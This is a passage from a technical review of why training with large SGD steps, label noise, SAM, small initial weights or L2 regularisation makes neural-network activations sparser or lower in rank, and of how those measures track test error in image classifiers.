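The Jacobian rank is the number of singular values of J above a small cut-off. In the small ReLU network, J includes the columns of H, up to a constant, so its exact rank is at least that of H. The other columns of J also depend on the outgoing weights, so the Jacobian rank can change while the activations stay the same. Since JJᵀ contains the neural tangent kernel for every pair of inputs, the rank of J is also the number of independent output patterns the linearised network can produce on those inputs. Deep networks usually have far more parameters than there are inputs to evaluate, so the number of inputs determines the maximum possible rank.

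Local rank concerns the derivatives of a layer with respect to the input. Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, defined it for layer l as

LRₗ = the average over inputs x of rank(∂zₗ/∂x),

where zₗ(x) is the vector of the layer's values before the ReLU. At a given input, this is the number of independent directions in which the layer's values move when the input changes slightly. Input directions outside that number have no effect on the layer near x. In Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, the definition also averages over small random changes to the biases. Both papers use a thresholded rank in practice, so shrinking weights can lower the result just by making the derivatives smaller.

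Local rank can be much lower than activation rank. Suppose a classifier produces exactly the same activations for all images of a class, and the activations stay constant around each image. Its local rank would be 0, but with ten classes the activation matrix could have rank 10. Or suppose the input is a position along a line and each of 100 neurons responds only on its own short stretch. The activation matrix can then have rank 100, but the local rank cannot exceed 1 because the input varies in only one dimension.

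Patel and Shwartz Ziv trained fully connected networks on synthetic data and on MNIST handwritten digits, and found that the local rank fell in every layer late in training. Patel and Montúfar also saw a sudden late drop on synthetic data, but more complicated changes on other datasets. They also related local rank to how a ReLU network divides its input space into regions where its output is linear. Their bounds imply that a low density of region boundaries near the data limits the thresholded local rank, and that low local ranks limit this density if the derivatives stay bounded.

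*Mind the Phase*, a 2026 paper on walking robots, separately measures the rank of the weights, the activations and the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. It uses the same entropy formula for all three and compares a robot's swing and stance phases using the same number of states from each, so differences in formula or sample size cannot explain the results. The paper notes that the rank of the activations can collapse even when the weight matrices keep a high rank.

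### Sparse layers can have full rank

The sparsity of a layer's activations does not determine their rank. If each of 100 inputs activates only its own neuron, with strength 1, H is the 100 × 100 identity matrix. Only 1% of its entries are non-zero, but all its singular values are equal and its rank is 100, or 99 after centring. If every neuron instead outputs 1 on every input, H is a matrix of ones, which has no zero entries but has rank one.

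The feature sparsity coefficient depends partly on rank, because it merges correlated neurons. Suppose that all 100 neurons give identical outputs, which are stronger for some inputs than for others. The non-zero fraction is 100% and the rank is one, but merging leaves a single distinct neuron, so the coefficient is 1%. The identity matrix has the same coefficient, although its rank after centring is 99, compared with 1 for the identical neurons.

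A very low rank can force the coefficient to be low. If the centred activations occupy only two dimensions, at most 19 varying neurons can have pairwise correlations that are all below 0.95. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, those 19 contribute at most 1.9% to the coefficient. This limit rises quickly with the number of dimensions and hardly matters once there are about ten.

Adding dead or duplicate neurons lowers the coefficient but hardly affects rank. Adding neurons that never fire leaves every singular value unchanged. Replacing each neuron with two identical copies multiplies every singular value by √2, which can change only the thresholded rank. Rotating the activation space can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one, but it preserves all the singular values and therefore every measure of rank.

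## Why would training make hidden activations sparser or lower in rank?

The usual training loss measures only how well a network's outputs match their targets, so it does not directly favour sparse or low-rank activations. Any such tendency must come from the noise in the updates, the initial weights, the training method or a penalty on the weights. Theorists have worked out mechanisms for all of these, but most of the proofs concern linear networks, and extending them to deep ReLU networks is still largely conjecture.

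### Large steps keep the noise going

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one training example i at random and changes the weights by −ηeᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the network's error on that example. Full-batch gradient descent averages this change over all n examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues, in their study of large step sizes, rewrote SGD as full-batch gradient descent with noisy labels. If every label yⱼ becomes yⱼ + ξⱼ, the full-batch step is

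−(η/n) Σⱼ (eⱼ − ξⱼ)∇f(xⱼ).

This equals the SGD step if ξⱼ = eⱼ for the examples SGD did not pick, which cancels their errors, and ξᵢ = −(n − 1)eᵢ for the one it picked, which multiplies its error by n.

The noise on each label has mean zero and variance (n − 1)eⱼ². With n = 1,000 examples, an error of eⱼ = 0.1 gives label noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Averaged over the labels, the variance is proportional to the training loss, so the noise disappears as the network fits its data. With small steps, this can happen before the noise has had much effect.

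Large steps can stop the loss from falling, which is the loss stabilisation that Andriushchenko and colleagues observed. This can happen even in a model with a single weight, such as f(x) = xθ², where the correct value is θ = 1 and the loss on the training input x = 1 is ¼(1 − θ²)². Each step of size η replaces θ with θ + ηθ(1 − θ²). Close to θ = 1, this multiplies the distance from 1 by about 1 − 2η, so when η is above 1, each step overshoots and leaves θ further from 1 on the other side. Larger deviations bring θ back. With η = 1.2, θ ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, and the loss alternates between 0.054 and 0.022 instead of falling to zero.

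Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with random inputs, provided their sizes differ by less than about 12%. For larger networks, loss stabilisation has only been observed in experiments, and in some cases they had to increase the step size gradually to obtain it.

If the loss stays near a level δ, the label noise stays at a roughly constant strength. They therefore modelled this phase of training with a stochastic differential equation,

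dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ) Jᵀ dB,

where L is the training loss, J is the Jacobian, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, with one component per training label. Noise on label i moves the weights along ∇f(xᵢ), so a weight that affects none of the training outputs receives no noise.

The equation models SGD only approximately. For instance, it gives every label equally strong noise, whereas in SGD the strength depends on each example's error. In simulations of small networks, it reproduced the falls in Jacobian rank and in the feature sparsity coefficient after the researchers tuned the noise strength for each network. Without the noise term, neither measure fell.

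### Multiplicative noise and sparse linear models

Random noise can shrink a number even when it leaves the expected value unchanged. Suppose each step multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. One increase and one decrease together multiply the number by 0.75, so after 50 of each it is less than a millionth of its original size.

A diagonal linear network, f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, has noise of this kind. The derivative of f with respect to uⱼ is vⱼxⱼ, so the noise in uⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, and the noise in vⱼ is proportional to uⱼ. Once both are close to zero, they receive almost no noise and stay there unless the gradient moves them away.

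Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, proved that this produces sparse solutions in a closely related network whose coefficients are βⱼ = θⱼ². If E is the squared error and ν is the strength of the label noise, then

d log βⱼ = −(∂E/∂βⱼ + νcⱼ) dt + noise,

where cⱼ is the mean square of input j. The extra term νcⱼ is what one would get by adding the penalty ν Σⱼ cⱼβⱼ to the error. Regression with a penalty of this form is the Lasso, a standard method for finding sparse solutions.

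According to the theorem, coefficients outside the true sparse solution go to zero exponentially fast, while the rest fluctuate near their correct values. If the noise is too strong, all the coefficients go to zero. One experiment used 40 examples and 100 inputs, only four of which mattered. Gradient descent and SGD both found the sparse solution when label noise was added, and neither found it when there was no added noise.

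The proof assumes infinitesimal steps, deliberately added noise of constant strength and irrelevant inputs that don't correlate too strongly with the relevant ones. In *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved that if ordinary SGD with finite steps converges to a perfect fit, it reaches approximately the solution that infinitesimal steps would reach from smaller initial weights, which tends to be sparser. Large steps consistently helped SGD on sparse problems but could hurt full-batch gradient descent, so large steps alone aren't enough to recover sparse solutions. One possible problem is uneven shrinkage, which penalises some coefficients more than others and can favour the wrong ones.

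Label noise can also reduce the number of examples needed when training starts in the lazy regime. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) considers a target that depends on κ of d inputs. To recover it, gradient descent needs a number of examples proportional to d, whereas SGD with label noise needs about κ ln d, up to logarithmic factors. For ten relevant inputs out of 10,000, κ ln d is about 92.

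### The conjecture for ReLU networks

In the stochastic differential equation, the noise in each weight is proportional to the length of the column of J for that weight. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjectured that, as in the diagonal network, the noise shrinks these columns wherever the network doesn't need them to fit the data.

Take the small ReLU network again, without its constant factor: f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ(x). The column of J for the outgoing weight aⱼ is then neuron j's column of the activation matrix. The columns for wⱼ contain aⱼxᵢ for inputs that activate the neuron and zero for all others. The squared lengths of the neuron's columns add up to

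Σᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ)² + aⱼ² Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²1ⱼ(xᵢ).

Both sums fall if the neuron fires on fewer training inputs, which is why the conjecture predicts sparsity.

Smaller weights would also lower the total, so the conjecture requires a reason for the neuron's weights not to simply shrink. Part of the reason is that the network still has to fit the data. Multiplying wⱼ by a constant and dividing aⱼ by it leaves the output unchanged, and the best constant reduces the total to twice the square root of the product of the two sums. The total can fall further only if the neuron contributes less to the output or fires on fewer inputs.

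A neuron that is inactive on every training input has only zeros in its columns, so it receives neither gradient nor noise. In a network with one hidden layer, it then stays inactive. The same mechanism could therefore produce both selective neurons and dead ones.

The argument for low rank is less direct. When several neurons fire on similar inputs and help fit the same part of the data, the gradient can align them, which makes their columns in the Jacobian J proportional and lowers its rank. In a regression problem with 12 points and 100 neurons, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the rank of J fell because activations, not weights, became zero. They also cite an earlier proof that label noise reduces the sum of the squared entries of J near a minimum of the loss. They did not prove their conjecture for the high-loss phase, when the sparsity appears.

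### Label noise and rank in linear networks

Proofs about rank exist for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLU. *SGD vs GD* (Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion, 2024) collects both layers' weights in a matrix Θ with one row per hidden neuron. A gradient step multiplies Θ by I + ηA, where the non-zero eigenvalues of A come in pairs, a and −a. If ηa = 0.1, the step stretches one direction by 10% and shrinks another by 10%, so the product of the two factors is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier coin-flip example, but the two factors apply to two directions instead of two moments.

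Varre and colleagues proved that with infinitesimal steps and no noise, det(ΘᵀΘ) stays constant, so Θ keeps full rank if it starts with it. With label noise, they proved that the determinant falls to zero exponentially, whatever the initial weights. For ordinary SGD, the determinant's total decrease depends on the loss accumulated over training, so a long phase at high loss should simplify the network more.

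A determinant of zero means only that Θ has lost at least one dimension. Because Θ contains both layers, this can happen without changing the rank of the hidden activations, for example if every neuron's outgoing weight becomes the same linear function of its incoming weights. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs and outputs combined, the determinant is zero from the start, so the result does not describe an effect of training. Varre and colleagues derived an equation for the first layer's singular values, in which the noise pushes the values apart and pulls the redundant ones towards zero, but a full solution remains an open problem.

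*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows individual neurons in a wide, single-output network, starting from lazy training. Label noise makes the outgoing weights oscillate, which shrinks the incoming weights. Once these are small, the neurons turn towards the direction that fits the data. If all of them aligned perfectly, the hidden activations would have rank one.

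Zhang and colleagues proved the parts of this sequence separately. They proved that label noise takes the neurons out of the lazy regime, but they proved the further shrinkage only for a simplified random process and the alignment only for gradient descent without noise. They also assumed a very small learning rate, whereas loss stabilisation comes from large steps, and they left non-linear activations to future work.

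At the last hidden layer, the gradient with respect to the activations is the output error multiplied by the transposed output weights, so *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) bounds the rank of the gradient noise by the number of outputs. In a ten-class classifier, this noise occupies at most ten dimensions, all of which the output layer already uses. It can affect other directions only indirectly, through updates to earlier layers, so it is a less natural explanation for why unused dimensions disappear from the last hidden layer.

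### How SAM lowers activations

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes the gradient at that point and then applies it to the original weights. For small ρ and a loss ℓ on one example,

∇ℓ(θ + ρ∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖) ≈ ∇[ℓ(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖],

so SAM approximately adds a penalty on the length of the gradient.

Andriushchenko and colleagues, in their paper on SAM, worked out what this penalty does to a ReLU network with one hidden layer. For the loss ½e², the gradient has length |e|·‖∇f‖, where

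‖∇f‖² = Σⱼ [hⱼ(x)² + aⱼ²‖x‖²1ⱼ(x)].

Differentiating the penalty with respect to wⱼ gives two terms. One comes from |e| and only enlarges the usual step towards fitting the data. The other comes from ‖∇f‖ and subtracts ηρ|e|hⱼ(x)x/‖∇f‖ from wⱼ. This lowers the pre-activation wⱼ·x, the neuron's value before the ReLU, by

ηρ|e| · hⱼ(x)‖x‖² / ‖∇f‖.

The amount is positive for active neurons and zero for inactive ones. It is proportional to the error, so the effect is strongest early in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, to first order in ρ, every SAM update contains this component.

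This does not prove that neurons switch off. The decrease is proportional to the pre-activation, so on a single input it normally brings the pre-activation closer to zero without making it negative. However, updates on one input can switch a neuron off on another. For example, if wⱼ = (2, −1.45), the pre-activations on the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 2 and 0.04. If updates on the first input reduce the first weight to 1.9, the pre-activations become 1.9 and −0.02, and the neuron no longer responds to the second input.

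In an experiment with three teacher neurons and 100 student neurons, SAM lowered the feature rank from 19 to 4, measured at a stricter variance threshold of 99.99%. With the largest radius, ρ = 0.6, 90 of the 100 student neurons were inactive on every training input, and their inactivity accounted for most of the fall in rank.

Unlike SAM, which changes the direction of wⱼ, weight decay multiplies wⱼ by a number slightly below 1 at each step. This leaves the sign of every pre-activation unchanged, so weight decay cannot switch a neuron off by itself. In the teacher experiment, weight norms rose with ρ, whereas weight decay would shrink them. Zhang and colleagues did see the first layer's weights shrink at the start of SAM training, but in a linear network, which has no ReLUs to switch off. They take SAM's similarity to label noise as a sign that the two methods share a mechanism, which they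 support with experiments but have not proved.

SAM lowers feature rank in vision transformers, but not by making ReLUs inactive. Each block in these networks adds its output to a running sum. In a transformer trained to match images with captions, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that nearly every attention block raised the feature rank of this sum, but by less when ρ was larger, which accounted for most of the reduction in rank. The number of active units did not change in the blocks that contain GeLUs, which are similar to ReLUs. SAM lowered the rank of the text features even when the text encoder was frozen and only one linear layer on top of it was trainable. The derivation for ReLU networks doesn't apply to that layer, and the paper does not identify the mechanism there.

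### Linear networks learn one mode at a time

Low rank can also arise without noise or SAM, if the initial weights are small. Consider a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The average of yxᵀ over the data is the input-output correlation matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits the task into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the input to one pattern in the output, with a strength sₖ. If the network's own strength in mode k is mₖ, and its initial weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the modes, then

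dmₖ/dt = 2mₖ(sₖ − mₖ).

The factor mₖ appears because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights. Growth is therefore slow while a mode is weak, and modes with stronger correlations grow sooner. Starting from mₖ = 0.001, modes with sₖ = 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final strength at times 1.04, 1.90 and 3.45. In linear regression, which has no hidden layer, the equation would be dmₖ/dt = sₖ − mₖ, and all three modes would reach half their final strength at time 0.69.

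Nam and colleagues describe this as the source of the low-rank bias in rich training. The correlation matrix has one row per output, so a network with ten outputs has at most ten modes to learn, however wide its hidden layers are. Varre and colleagues note that the original analysis required an initialisation that depended on the data, and that later work relaxed this condition.

The feature rank can be low after training even though gradient descent with infinitesimal steps provably preserves the exact rank of Θ. Traces of the random initial weights remain, which keeps the exact rank the same. The feature rank is low if those weights were small, because the learned modes are then much larger than the traces. Large initial weights, as in lazy training, continue to fill many dimensions.

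### Neural collapse in the last hidden layer

Classifiers show an extreme form of this low-rank structure in their last hidden layer. Late in training, the activations for all images of a class converge to the class mean μᵢ, and the class means become evenly spaced around their overall mean μ̄. For C classes,

(μᵢ − μ̄)·(μⱼ − μ̄) ∝ 1ᵢⱼ − 1/C,

where 1ᵢⱼ is one if i = j and zero otherwise. This is neural collapse. With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, which occupies two dimensions. With ten equally common classes, the centred activations occupy nine dimensions with equal variance, so the feature rank is exactly 9.

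Nam and colleagues linked neural collapse to the idea that a network learns no more than it needs. They proved that if a network classifies every input perfectly, and its last hidden layer represents only the functions that its outputs compute, all with equal strength, apart from a constant, then both conditions for neural collapse hold. The proof does not show that training must reach such activations. It also applies to any assignment of labels to inputs, including shuffled labels.

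Neural collapse doesn't limit the number of active neurons. Adding the same constant to every activation doesn't change the distances between the class means or their dimension, but it can make every neuron active on every input. Collapse also doesn't force a low rank if a network has more classes than neurons in its last layer, as in the vision transformers that Andriushchenko and colleagues tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

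Neural collapse is defined for the last hidden layer, but a weaker version can spread to earlier layers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured SAM's effect on ResNets at the third of four groups of layers.

### L2 regularisation and what the next layer needs

L2 regularisation adds a penalty λ‖W‖² on the squared size of the weights, and weight decay is its usual implementation. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, rewrote the penalty in terms of activations. Let Zₗ be the values of layer l before the ReLU and Hₗ₋₁ the activations of the layer below, here with one column per training input. The smallest weights that turn one into the other are ZₗHₗ₋₁⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, so the total loss becomes

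training error + λ Σₗ ‖ZₗHₗ₋₁⁺‖².

The size of a hidden layer's activations affects two terms of the L2 penalty, because larger activations require larger weights below the layer but allow smaller weights above it. If a direction has size z in the hidden layer and must have size y in the output, the penalty is z² + (y/z)², which is lowest at z = √y. If the output doesn't depend on the direction, only z² remains, which is lowest at zero. L2 regularisation therefore removes directions that the next layer doesn't use, including those left over from the initial weights.

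In linear networks, the pressure from weight decay towards low rank grows with depth. With L layers of weights, producing a singular value s in the overall input-output matrix requires a sum of squared weights of at least L·s^(2/L). For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 4 and one with singular values 5 and 0 both require a sum of 25 with a single layer. With two layers, the first matrix requires 14 and the second 10, and with four layers they require 14.9 and 8.9.

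For ReLU networks, Jacot and colleagues proved that any local minimum of the regularised loss needs at most N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer, where N is the number of training inputs. When they trained a network with 50 neurons per layer on 42 images of three digits, the neurons lined up along three rays. Neurons on the same ray have proportional activations, so one of them could replace the rest. The bound is too loose to explain this, since it allows 1,806 neurons for 42 images and about 2.5 billion for 50,000.

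Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied how the L2 penalty and the noise in SGD together lower the rank of linear networks with at least two hidden layers. The penalty creates low-rank local minima, but the regularised loss also has minima whose rank is too high, and gradient descent can get stuck at one of these. The noise means that SGD always has some probability of jumping to a lower rank, and Wang and Jacot proved that it eventually enters a low-rank region and never leaves.

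### Which mechanism predicts what

| Mechanism | More zero activations? | Lower rank? | Layers | Strongest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from large steps | Yes, by conjecture | Yes, by conjecture | All | Sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks |
| SAM | Yes, in ReLU layers | Yes, when whole neurons switch off | All, but not always through ReLUs | The extra update term for one hidden layer |
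| Mode-by-mode learning | No | Yes, at most the number of outputs | All hidden layers of a linear network | Linear networks with small initial weights |
| Neural collapse | No | Yes, one less than the number of classes | Last hidden layer | Collapse follows from ideal activations |
| L2 regularisation | Not directly | Yes | All hidden layers | Low-rank penalty in linear networks |

Only the first two mechanisms should make neurons fire on fewer inputs. But any of the mechanisms can lower the feature sparsity coefficient, because it merges neurons whose activations are proportional. Comparing the coefficient with the non-zero fraction helps to separate the cases. If both fall, neurons are becoming inactive on more inputs, as the theories of large steps and SAM predict. If only the coefficient falls, neurons are aligning, which L2 regularisation or small initial weights could explain.

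The layer where the rank falls also helps identify the cause. Neural collapse predicts a feature rank of 9 in the last hidden layer of a ten-class network, and finding that rank there gives little evidence about earlier layers. A fall in the middle of the network suggests one of the other mechanisms, and if the number of active neurons hasn't changed there, inactive ReLUs cannot be the cause.

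## Do sparsity and rank follow what image classifiers learn?

Training methods that lower an image classifier's test error often make its hidden layers sparser or lower in rank. But the link is loose, since a network can keep losing rank while its test error rises, and the more accurate of two networks with different architectures may have the higher rank. The link is clearest in small networks whose correct solution is known in advance.

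### Step size in networks with a known solution

In their study of large step sizes, Andriushchenko and colleagues generated data from a random teacher network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The student network had ten neurons in each hidden layer, enough to copy the teacher exactly, but it trained on only 50 examples, which many wrong solutions could also fit. An exact copy needs only two distinct neurons per layer, so its feature sparsity coefficient would be at most 20%.

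They compared a medium, constant step size with a large one that they reduced after 10%, 30% or 50% of training. With the large step size, the training loss leveled off at about 0.03 and stayed there until they reduced the step size. During this phase the Jacobian rank fell, and so did the coefficient in both hidden layers. Longer phases led to sparser features and a lower test loss. All runs reached the same training loss of 0.001, so a closer fit to the training data can't explain the differences in test loss.

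Two trivial explanations cannot account for the fall in Jacobian rank. The cut-off was relative to the largest singular value, so shrinking all the derivatives equally would not have changed the rank. The measurement also used as many new inputs as the network had parameters, so the number of inputs did not limit the rank.

They also returned to the teacher with two-dimensional inputs, starting from weights large enough that small steps would give lazy training. Small steps left the neurons close to their initial directions, while large steps made them cluster around the teacher's directions and made the features sparser. This is the most direct evidence that the coefficient can follow feature learning, because the teacher determines which features the network should find.

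The loss can level off without the features becoming sparse. In a diagonal linear network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered, full-batch gradient descent with large steps also made the loss level off, but the solution was much less sparse than with SGD, and the test loss did not improve. Steps that are too large can also keep a network from fitting its training data, as happened in a regression problem with 12 points when the peak step size was raised further.

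### DenseNet-100 on photographs

Andriushchenko and colleagues then trained DenseNet-100, a 100-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They used a basic setting and a stronger one with momentum and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Neither used weight decay. The Jacobian would have had about a trillion entries, so they measured only the feature sparsity coefficient.

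Networks trained with large steps typically had coefficients of 10–20% at the last block, compared with 50–60% for small steps, and also had lower test errors. On CIFAR-100 in the basic setting, the test error was 35% with large steps and 60% with small ones. Keeping the steps large for longer lowered both the coefficient and the test error, and the same pattern appeared in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

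The small-step values are close to what an untrained network would give, since neurons with random weights fire on roughly half the images. The researchers also examined the filters of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Filters are the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. With small steps, the filters in early and middle layers stayed very close to their random initial values, which the researchers took as a sign that those layers had learned no features.

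That check is limited because it was a visual comparison of weights in four layers, and small changes to many weights can add up to a larger change in the activations. The DenseNets trained with small steps had also learned something useful, since an error of 60% on CIFAR-100 means 40% of their answers were correct, compared with 1% for guessing.

The coefficient fell gradually until the researchers reduced the step size, and the network fit its training data closely only afterward. It is less clear when sparsity changed relative to test performance, because the main comparison is between the final errors of runs with different schedules. A longer phase of large steps might lower the coefficient and the test error through separate mechanisms. The researchers caution that, on natural datasets, it "remains to be seen whether they are causally related." Learning-rate tests with known input features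 address this question more directly.

### SAM keeps lowering rank after it stops helping

SAM is a useful test because researchers can increase its radius ρ until it harms the network. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' teacher experiment, SAM lowered the feature rank from 19 to 4, left as few as 10 of the 100 neurons active, and improved test performance. Copying the teacher takes three dimensions, so a rank of 4 is close to the ideal. The rank of 19 is less informative because the researchers measured it on only 20 training examples, so it could not have been higher.

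They also trained ResNet-18 with a range of radii ρ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, once with a small learning rate and no momentum or weight decay, and once with all the standard improvements. On every dataset and in both settings, feature rank fell steadily as ρ increased, but test error fell at first and then rose.

These ranks come from the third of the network's four blocks, because neural collapse hides SAM's effect at the last one. On CIFAR-10, the last block's rank converged to 10, the number of classes, even without SAM. With SAM, it was lower early in training but ended slightly above 10. Measuring only the last block after training would therefore make SAM appear to raise the rank.

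The paper gives paired numbers for ASAM and GAM, two later variants of SAM, on CIFAR-10:

| ASAM radius | Test error | Feature rank | GAM radius | Test error | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29% | 5,048 | 0 | 4.04% | 7,633 |
| 0.5 | 6.53% | 4,801 | 0.2 | 3.65% | 7,381 |
| 1 | 6.38% | 4,699 | 0.4 | 3.64% | 7,303 |
| 2 | 7.12% | 4,578 | 0.8 | 3.81% | 6,897 |
| 4 | 10.64% | 4,383 | 1.6 | 4.81% | 6,927 |

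The ASAM network with the lowest rank has by far the highest error. The networks with radius 0 and radius 2 have similar errors, but their ranks differ by 470. The best ASAM network has a rank only 7% below that of the ordinarily trained network, so little of the reduction is useful. The GAM experiments used a larger ResNet, which had lower errors and higher ranks, so comparing rank across the two architectures would be misleading.

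At moderate radii, the lower-rank features were still useful for other tasks. The researchers used the third-block features of networks trained on one dataset to classify images from another by finding the ten most similar examples. SAM improved accuracy here too. The researchers separately tested whether low rank itself helps by imposing it directly.

Inactive neurons account for only part of the reduction in feature rank in deep networks. In a ResNet-18 whose blocks end in a ReLU, all the neurons in the last block were active on at least some training images after ordinary training, compared with 77% after SAM with ρ = 0.6. A neuron counted as active if it reached 5% of the largest value in the layer. The number of active neurons and the feature rank followed slightly different trends, which suggests that another mechanism also reduced the rank.

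SAM kept the rank lower throughout training. In the setting with standard improvements, rank dropped suddenly at the start and then rose gradually, both with and without SAM, so rank can rise while a network is still learning. The researchers traced this pattern to the large initial learning rate.

### Transformers and mixers on ImageNet

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured four vision transformers and one MLP-Mixer, all publicly available and trained on ImageNet. An MLP-Mixer combines information from different parts of an image with small fully connected networks instead of attention. The researchers could include the last block here because neural collapse does not force a low rank with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the feature rank of three of the networks with standard training and with SAM.

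| Position | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | 412 → 346 | 387 → 250 | 425 → 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 → 426 | 595 → 314 | 301 → 477 |
| Last block | 680 → 617 | 903 → 820 | 695 → 620 |

Rank was lower with SAM than with standard training in 14 of the 15 comparisons across the five networks. The exception was the mixer after three quarters of its blocks, where the rank was 301 with standard training and 477 with SAM. This may be partly because the standard mixer's rank dips at that point before more than doubling by the last block, while the SAM mixer's rank has no such dip. Earlier work cited in the paper found that SAM helps mixers generalise as well as transformers, so the higher rank doesn't mean SAM failed.

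The comparison shows that SAM usually lowers rank in large classifiers. It measures only finished networks, and it lists no error rates next to the ranks, so it doesn't show whether the networks with the largest reductions improved the most.

### When rank falls during training

Patel and Shwartz Ziv observed in 2024 that local rank fell late in training. They also trained networks with an adjustable pressure to discard information about the input. When they weakened this pressure, local rank rose and accuracy fell on both MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images.

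Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that rank fell earlier in training. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply after a short initial phase. The two results do not conflict, because local rank is based on derivatives with respect to the input, whereas Li and Xu based their measure on the activations. Neither paper compares the timing of the fall with changes in test error, so they do not establish which changed first.

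Li and Xu's "effective rank" comes from a theoretical bound on the gap between training and test error. It depends on the layer's activations multiplied by the size of the network's weights, so it can fall because the weights get smaller rather than because the features get simpler. It can also be zero, unlike the entropy formula for effective rank, which always gives at least 1.

Their results for ResNets show how much this matters. The test errors below are the sums of the reported training errors and generalisation gaps.

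| Network | Test error | Rank, summed over layers | Rank of the input images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 7.7% | 23,432 | 384 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.0% | 37,768 | 384 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.3% | 27,564 | 17 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.4% | 16,294 | 0 |
| ResNet-74 | 6.2% | 11,401 | 0 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.8% | 6,925 | 0 |

From ResNet-32 onwards, deeper networks have lower ranks and mostly lower errors, but the lower ranks don't necessarily show that learning compresses the features. The last column gives the rank of the CIFAR-10 images before the network processes them. Training can't change those images, so the fall in their measured rank from 384 to zero must come from the scaling or from the cut-off, which Li and Xu chose separately for each network. The same factors affect the measured ranks of the hidden layers.

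Many of the larger values are also the highest the method could produce. To save memory, Li and Xu compressed each layer's activations to at most an eighth of their original dimension before computing the rank. The value of 384 is exactly an eighth of the images' 3,072 dimensions. All five ResNet-20 layers for which they list individual values are at this limit, as is the final layer of every ResNet, where the value is always 8 out of 64.

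The MNIST results are more informative, since Li and Xu did not compress those activations and the rank of the input images stayed between 704 and 713. Of the networks' nine hidden layers, the first two always had 2,048 neurons, while the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. In the last hidden layer, the rank was 13 in the narrowest network and 14 in the widest, despite the 64-fold difference in width. The ten-digit task apparently determined how many dimensions that layer used.

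On MNIST, however, test error did not follow the rank. The summed rank fell from 4,970 in the narrowest network to 3,908 in the widest, but the test error was about 2.1% in both. Nearly all of the difference in rank came from the second hidden layer.

### More accurate classifiers can have higher rank

Low rank looks less favourable when many different classifiers are compared. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) measured the participation ratio of the last representation in 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families. More accurate classifiers tended to have higher participation ratios. After adjustment for the number of parameters, the correlation between the two was 0.67 on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images.

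Yadav also divided the last layer's participation ratio by the first layer's and defined total compression as the logarithm of the result. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.65 on ImageNet, so networks whose dimension fell more from first to last layer, or rose less, tended to be more accurate. This seems to contradict the first result, but both can hold if accurate networks have especially high participation ratios in their first layer. In that case, total compression may reflect the start of the network more than the features used to classify.

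The classifiers differed in architecture, depth and training method, any of which could affect both accuracy and dimension. Depth alone correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.64. The result is therefore compatible with SAM lowering both rank and error within a single architecture.

Yadav then trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the participation ratio rose with accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.98. The least accurate network (84.0%) had a participation ratio of 1.9, and the most accurate (95.3%) had one of 4.2. In eight language networks fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, the participation ratio instead fell with accuracy, from 4.43 in the least accurate network to 1.27 in the most accurate, with a correlation of −0.96.

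Neural collapse could explain both signs. It gives a participation ratio of 9 with ten equally common classes and 1 with two, so the better networks would approach the collapsed value from opposite sides. However, a separate experiment in the same paper doesn't fit this explanation. It found a participation ratio of 9.8 in a ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 86.8% on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet-18 among the 11 networks had an accuracy of 94.4% and a ratio of only 4.1.

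Yadav calls the participation ratio a "leading indicator" because, across the 11 networks, it predicted final accuracy earlier in training than current accuracy did. This result compares networks with one another, so it does not show that the ratio rises before accuracy within a single run. An architecture that suits the task could have a higher participation ratio from the start, and 11 networks from six families are too few to rule that out.

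### Networks that generalise long after fitting

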